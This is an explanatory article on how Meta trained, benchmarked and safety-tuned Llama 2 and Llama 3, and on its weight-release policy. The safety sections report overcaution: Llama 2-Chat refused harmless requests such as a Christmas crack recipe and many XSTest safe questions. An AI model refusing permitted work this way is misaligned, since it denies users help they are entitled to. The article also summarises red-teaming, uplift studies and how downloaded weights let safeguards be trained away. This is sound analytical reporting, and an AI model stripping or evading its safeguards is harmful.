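Meta attributes Llama 3's gains over Llama 2 mainly to better, more varied data and larger-scale training. About 50 percent of the tokens were general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent text in languages other than English. To choose this mix, the team trained several small models on each candidate mix and used them to predict how a large model would perform on it. It then trained a larger model on the chosen mix to check the result. It also cut back subjects over-represented on the web, such as arts and entertainment.

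To select training text, the team had Llama 2's chat model judge a sample of web documents against a description of the quality they wanted. They then trained a much smaller model on those judgements to score the documents. Other classifiers, also trained on Llama 2's labels, identified pages with code or mathematical reasoning. One crude cleaning step deleted any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. This removed menus and cookie warnings along with some good text, but test results still improved strongly.

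With Llama 3's new vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token holds an average of 3.94 characters of English, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2. If all the text were English, Llama 3's 15.6 trillion training tokens would hold nearly ten times as much text as Llama 2's 2 trillion, although the token count rose less than eightfold.

The architecture changed little. The 405B model is a dense transformer with 126 layers, so every token passes through all of its parameters. The main alternative was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, using less compute. Meta chose the dense design because it expected training to be more stable. Meta reports that the loss rarely spiked and that it did not have to intervene to correct a diverging run.

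### 419 interruptions in 54 days

The hardware was less stable. Meta trained the 405B model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The team measured about 400 trillion operations per second per GPU at that scale, a speed at which the full training run would take about 67 days without interruption. The GPUs work in lockstep, so a single failure can force the entire job to restart. Over one 54-day period, the team counted 47 planned interruptions and 419 unexpected ones, or about one unexpected interruption every three hours.

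GPU faults caused 268 of the 419 stops, or 64 percent. (The paper prints 58.7 percent because its table gives the wrong share for the largest category, faulty GPUs.) The individual chips were not especially unreliable: if all 16,384 ran throughout the period, each would cause a stop about once in nine years. Stops were frequent because training needed all the chips at once. Automatic recovery handled nearly all the stops, and engineers had to make a major manual intervention only three times. The cluster spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. Midday heat slowed the chips enough to change the training speed by 1 to 2 percent over the day.

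### What the 405B model scored, and which gaps mean anything

Meta released the 405B model in July 2024. On every test below, it scored higher than the version of GPT-4 that Meta compared it with, and it usually scored a little lower than the best closed models. The scores are for the post-trained versions. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and MATH consists of competition mathematics problems.

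| Benchmark | Questions | Llama 3 405B | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% margin for Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 87.3 | 85.1 | 89.1 | 89.9 | ±0.6 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 | ±1.2 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 96.1 | 96.4 | ±0.9 |
| GPQA | 448 | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 | ±4.6 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 | ±4.8 |

The margins in the last column follow from a formula that the Llama 3 team took from Madaan and colleagues:

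margin = 1.96 × √(S(1 − S)/N),

where S is the score as a fraction and N is the number of questions. It estimates how much the score might have differed with another set of questions of the same kind. (For MMLU this is an approximation, because the reported score is not a simple average over questions.) Both models in a comparison have such a margin, so a gap between them should be about 1.4 times the single margin before it counts as more than luck. Since the models answer the same questions, a question-by-question comparison could detect somewhat smaller gaps.

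By this standard, Claude's 3-point lead on HumanEval, which amounts to five problems, is uninformative, as are the differences of less than a point between Llama 3, GPT-4o and Claude on GSM8K. Claude's 8.3-point lead on GPQA exceeds the roughly 6.5 points needed if both models answered all 448 questions of the main set. On MMLU, where about 0.8 points is enough, Llama 3 was clearly ahead of GPT-4 and behind Claude.

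But even the MMLU ranking depended on how Meta ran the test. The scores in the table come from prompts that included five worked examples. When the models got no examples and reasoned step by step before answering, Llama 3 scored 88.6 and Claude 88.3. The formula accounts only for variation from the choice of questions, so the Llama 3 team calls its intervals a lower bound on the real uncertainty.

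Chance also affects comparisons between training recipes. Madaan and colleagues' ten 7B models differed only in the random numbers from which training began, yet their HumanEval scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, averaged over the course of training. Two models trained with the same recipe would therefore differ by more than 3 points about one time in twenty. On HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions, the equivalent gap is 0.6 points. If a team chooses a data mix because it scores 2 points higher on HumanEval, the gain may be due to chance.

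Training text that contains the test questions can also inflate scores. The Llama 3 team searched its pretraining data for eight-token sequences from each benchmark. It flagged 85 percent of HellaSwag and estimated that the overlap had raised the 405B model's score by 14.3 points. The estimated gain was 1.3 points for GSM8K and zero for MATH. The team could not get a usable estimate for HumanEval or MMLU, the most quoted of these benchmarks, because the search flagged so many questions that too few clean ones remained for comparison.

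Open-weight and closed models have both improved greatly since then. By Raschka's measure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the 405B model was 71 days behind the best public closed models at its release. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Barry finds a longer lag in cybersecurity skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

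## Safety tuning, red-teaming and the release of the weights

Meta also taught its models to refuse harmful requests during post-training. Scialom led this stage for both Llama 2 and Llama 3. When the Llama 2 work began, the companies behind the leading chatbots had published little about how they did post-training. Scialom told Latent Space that the team had no idea whether it needed 100,000, 1 million or 10 million human annotations.

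### How Llama 2-Chat learned what to refuse

The team first trained the base model on 27,540 prompts with good responses, all written by annotators. For safety, the annotators wrote prompts that might draw out a harmful answer, along with the answer the model should give. Their guidelines covered crime, hateful or harmful content (including self-harm), and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice. A good answer dealt with any immediate danger, explained the risks and added further information where possible.

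After a few thousand safety examples, Touvron and colleagues noticed that the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's, so they stopped collecting written safety answers. Instead, annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, chose the better one and marked how much better it was. Meta collected 1,418,091 of these comparisons, some judged on helpfulness and others on safety.

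The comparisons trained reward models, which give each answer a score. Meta built them from the chat model by replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. Training minimised

−log σ(r_c − r_r − m),

where r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and the rejected answer, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The margin m is larger for pairs on which the annotator had a strong preference. With m at zero, the loss is 0.69 if both answers score the same and 0.13 if the chosen one leads by 2.

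Helpfulness and safety can conflict, so Meta trained a separate reward model for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, an explanation of how Ponzi schemes work scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help a user cheat car buyers scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. The safety model picked the same answer as the annotators in 94.3 percent of pairs where they had rated one answer significantly better. Where they had seen almost no difference, the match rate was 55.3 percent, slightly better than chance.

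At first, the team used the scores only to select training examples. The 70B model wrote several answers to each prompt, and all model sizes then trained on the best-scoring ones. Later the team added proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which the model writes an answer, receives a reward and adjusts its parameters, over and over. This required a single reward R from the safety score S and the helpfulness score H:

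R = S if the prompt carries a "risky" tag or S is below 0.15; otherwise R = H.

If an answer scores 0.10 for safety and 0.90 for helpfulness, its reward is 0.10 because the safety score is below 0.15. Making the answer more helpful would not raise the reward. If the safety score were 0.20, the reward would be 0.90 on an ordinary prompt and 0.20 on a tagged one.

The tags matter because the threshold caught only 55 percent of the unsafe answers in Meta's safety test set, though 89 percent of the answers below 0.15 were unsafe. Without a tag on the prompt, the unsafe answers it missed would have received their helpfulness score. The team also subtracted a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, to discourage answers that get high scores from the reward model but not from people.

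The last technique, context distillation, trains the model to respond as if it had been given an instruction. The team put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a risky prompt and collected the model's answer. It then trained the model to give that answer to the prompt alone. On harmless prompts, the technique caused more false refusals, and even on risky ones it could turn a good answer into a vague one. The team therefore used it only on risky prompts where the safety reward model scored the new answer higher than the original.

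### More safety data, more false refusals

To test whether safety training made Llama 2 less helpful, the team fine-tuned six versions of the model. All six used the same set of about 0.9 million helpfulness examples, while the amount of safety data rose in steps from none to about 0.1 million examples. Average safety scores rose substantially and average helpfulness scores stayed flat. Meta's own reward models produced the scores, so the result depends on their accuracy.

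Some answers also got worse even though the average stayed flat. One prompt asked the model to play a person with strong views on pizza and invited it out for a slice. Versions trained on up to half of the safety data stayed in character and scored between 0.81 and 0.92 for helpfulness. The version trained on all of it declined the invitation, objected to the word "abomination" and scored 0.04.

Touvron and colleagues counted false refusals separately. On the ordinary helpfulness prompts, false refusals rose from one to eight, or about 0.05 percent. On 210 borderline prompts, which sound dangerous but are harmless, the rate rose from 15 to 27 percent as the amount of safety data increased. One of these prompts asked for a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet, and the model refused on the grounds that crack is an illegal drug.

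Outside researchers found the same weakness. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill someone in a video game. With Meta's original system prompt, the 70B chat model fully refused 38 percent of them and partly refused another 21.6 percent, often by objecting first and then answering. Without it, the figures were 14 and 15.6 percent. Meta stopped using the prompt by default after this and other criticism.

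The questions were chosen to be difficult, so these rates don't show how often the model refuses safe questions in everyday use, but they do show that Llama 2-Chat was unusually cautious. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4 percent of the same questions and refused all but one of 200 unsafe ones. A 7B model from the French company Mistral refused almost none of the safe questions but complied with even the most unsafe requests. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals of safe questions to oversensitivity to particular words, which fits Meta's own examples.

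### Red-teaming and the human evaluation

More than 350 people took part in red-teaming Llama 2-Chat, including Meta employees, contractors and outside specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights. They tested whether the model would help with criminal planning, human trafficking or controlled substances, and whether it would produce sexual content, violate privacy or give bad health or financial advice. Separate tests covered nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues call the findings from these tests "marginal" and say the team dealt with them.

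The team measured how many prompts each tester found per hour that drew a violating answer from the model. For the 7B model, the number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. New versions of the model also resisted, on average, 90 percent of the prompts that had worked in the previous round. This is weaker evidence of improvement than the hourly rate, because the team trained on data from these exercises, while the hourly rate depended on testers finding new prompts. The paper gives no hourly rate for the 70B model. The exercises targeted only English output.

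For the final comparison with other chatbots, the team collected about 2,000 risky prompts. Three raters judged each answer on a five-point scale, and an answer counted as a violation if at least two of them gave it one of the two lowest ratings. Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was similar to or lower than its rivals', and ChatGPT and the open-weight Falcon had the next-lowest rates. Touvron and colleagues warn that the content standards were "likely to be biased towards the Llama 2-Chat models". Meta had trained its models to follow its own guidelines, so the test partly measured how closely other companies' models happened to match those guidelines. A low violation rate can also reflect short answers. Falcon usually wrote only a sentence or two, which left little room for harmful content but made its answers less helpful.

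### Balancing two error rates in Llama 3

The Llama 3 team trained the models to reduce both false refusals and safety violations. It added borderline prompts with helpful answers to the training data so that the models would learn to distinguish them from dangerous prompts. Larger models were better at this, and the 8B model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70B model to become comparably safe. The quality of the safety data mattered more than the quantity. Scialom told Latent Space that Llama 3's post-training contained basically no human-written answers, but annotators did write many of the safety responses.

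For Llama 3, the team also replaced PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one, instead of having the model write new answers for a reward model to score. The team found that DPO needed less compute for large models and gave better results, especially on following instructions.

Meta tested Llama 3's safety on its own benchmarks, with over 4,000 prompts for each language or capability. Without any added filter, the 405B model had a much lower violation rate than a competing open-weight model but refused more harmless requests. Meta also tested safety on long prompts, for which Xiong and colleagues had published no figures. On these, Llama 3 had lower violation and false refusal rates than one competitor, and a lower violation rate but more false refusals than another. Outsiders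 can't check these comparisons because Meta kept the prompts private and didn't name the competitors.

### Would the model help an attacker?

A model can break safety guidelines without giving an attacker anything they couldn't find with a web search. Meta therefore ran two studies of "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what existing tools provide.

To test whether the 405B model helps people carry out cyberattacks, the team recruited 62 volunteers inside Meta, half of them experienced in offensive security. Each attempted a simulated attack with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with the internet and the model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, neither novices nor experts did significantly better with the model. Because everyone used the model second, practice should have exaggerated its benefit, which makes the negative result a little stronger.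 However, a harder second task could have hidden a benefit, and no group did both tasks without the model as a check.

The team also let the models attack a vulnerable computer on their own. The 70B model failed to get in on all 20 of its runs, and the 405B model failed on all 23. With so few runs, the larger model's true success rate could have been as high as 12 percent. In another test, the 405B model complied with 10.4 percent of prompts asking it to run malicious code, compared with 3.8 percent for the 70B model.

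In the chemical and biological study, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. The teams had either no formal scientific training or a moderate amount. Control teams used only the internet, while the others also had Llama 3 with web search, a library of hundreds of relevant papers and tools for running calculations. Experts graded the plans on accuracy, detail, likelihood of avoiding detection and likelihood of success. The researchers found no significant uplift from Llama 3, either overall or for the 70B and 405B models separately, and judged the risk from release to be low.

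The published account does not give the number of participants, the scores or the smallest effect the study could have detected. The team says it checked beforehand that the sample was large enough, but readers can't tell whether "no significant uplift" rules out a moderate benefit or only a very large one. The study also tested written plans, so it gives no direct evidence of whether the model would help someone carry one out in a laboratory.

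### What Llama Guard 3 added and cost

Meta released Llama 3 with a separate filter, Llama Guard 3. This is an 8B Llama 3 model, fine-tuned to recognise 13 categories of harmful content and the abuse of code-running tools. Developers can use it to check the user's prompt, the model's answer or both. Across Meta's benchmarks it reduced violations by 65 percent on average, at the price of more false refusals. The table shows the changes relative to the 405B model without a filter:

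| Language | Violations, answers checked | False refusals, answers checked | Violations, both checked | False refusals, both checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −75% | +25% | −86% | +102% |
| German | −60% | +14% | −77% | +37% |
| Hindi | −54% | +14% | −71% | +62% |
| French | −45% | +4% | −59% | +29% |
| Italian | −34% | +5% | −48% | +29% |

Checking only the answers is the better choice for most purposes. In English, it removes three-quarters of the violations and raises false refusals by a quarter. Checking prompts as well removes another 11 percent of the original violations but results in twice as many false refusals as using no filter. A prompt alone often does not reveal whether the answer will be harmful. The filter was less effective in the other languages, where the 405B model's violations fell by 48 to 77 percent with both checks. Developers can switch the filter on for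 selected categories or leave it out.

### The case for and against releasing the weights

Touvron and colleagues argue that openness makes AI safer because academics, civil society and other companies can examine an open model and find its faults. They say it also makes AI more widely available, since small businesses can build on the model without paying for pretraining and expertise spreads beyond a few large companies. Meta released the weights with a licence, a policy banning illegal and harmful uses, and a guide for developers. Its decision to hold back the 34B model shows that release depended on testing.

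*XSTest* supports part of this argument, since outsiders found a fault and Meta changed its recommended settings. But Röttger and colleagues also tested GPT-4 through OpenAI's paid service, because finding false refusals requires access only to a model's answers, not its weights. Weights matter more for studying a model's internals or retraining it, as with the adjustment of position encoding that improved Llama 3 8B's accuracy on long texts.

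The main objection to releasing the weights is that anyone who downloads a model can train its safeguards away. Llama 2 users didn't need to do this, because Meta also released the base models, which had no safety tuning. On ToxiGen, a test of hateful output, the 70B base model produced toxic text 24.6 percent of the time and the chat version 0.01 percent. Touvron and colleagues told developers to add their own safety tuning to the base models, but a malicious user has no reason to do so.

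The best reply is that losing the safeguards matters little if the model adds nothing to what an attacker can already find. The uplift studies are therefore more relevant to the release decision than the violation rates. But this reply depends on the quality of those studies, and it has to be tested again for every more capable model. Meta can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so it can't correct them as it would a model on its own servers.

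### Meta's release policy since Llama 3

Meta released the first Llama 4 models with downloadable weights in April 2025. But a year later it released a proprietary model, Muse Spark, the first from its new Superintelligence Labs. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the release as a clean break from Llama, though Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised that new open models would follow.

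The first was Muse Glimmer, a 30B model for personal computers, released on 10 August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that Meta trained it on data generated by the closed Muse Spark models. On the same day, Zuckerberg published an essay urging the US government to reduce regulatory obstacles to open models. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists the licence as Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that, unlike Llama 2's terms, contains no list of banned uses. Meta said in its announcement, quoted by IT-Online, that it had assessed the model for open release under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

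On 15 October, Meta released the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, reports that Meta gave the model extra safety post-training and found that it met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta had launched a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, shortly before and wants to keep it proprietary.
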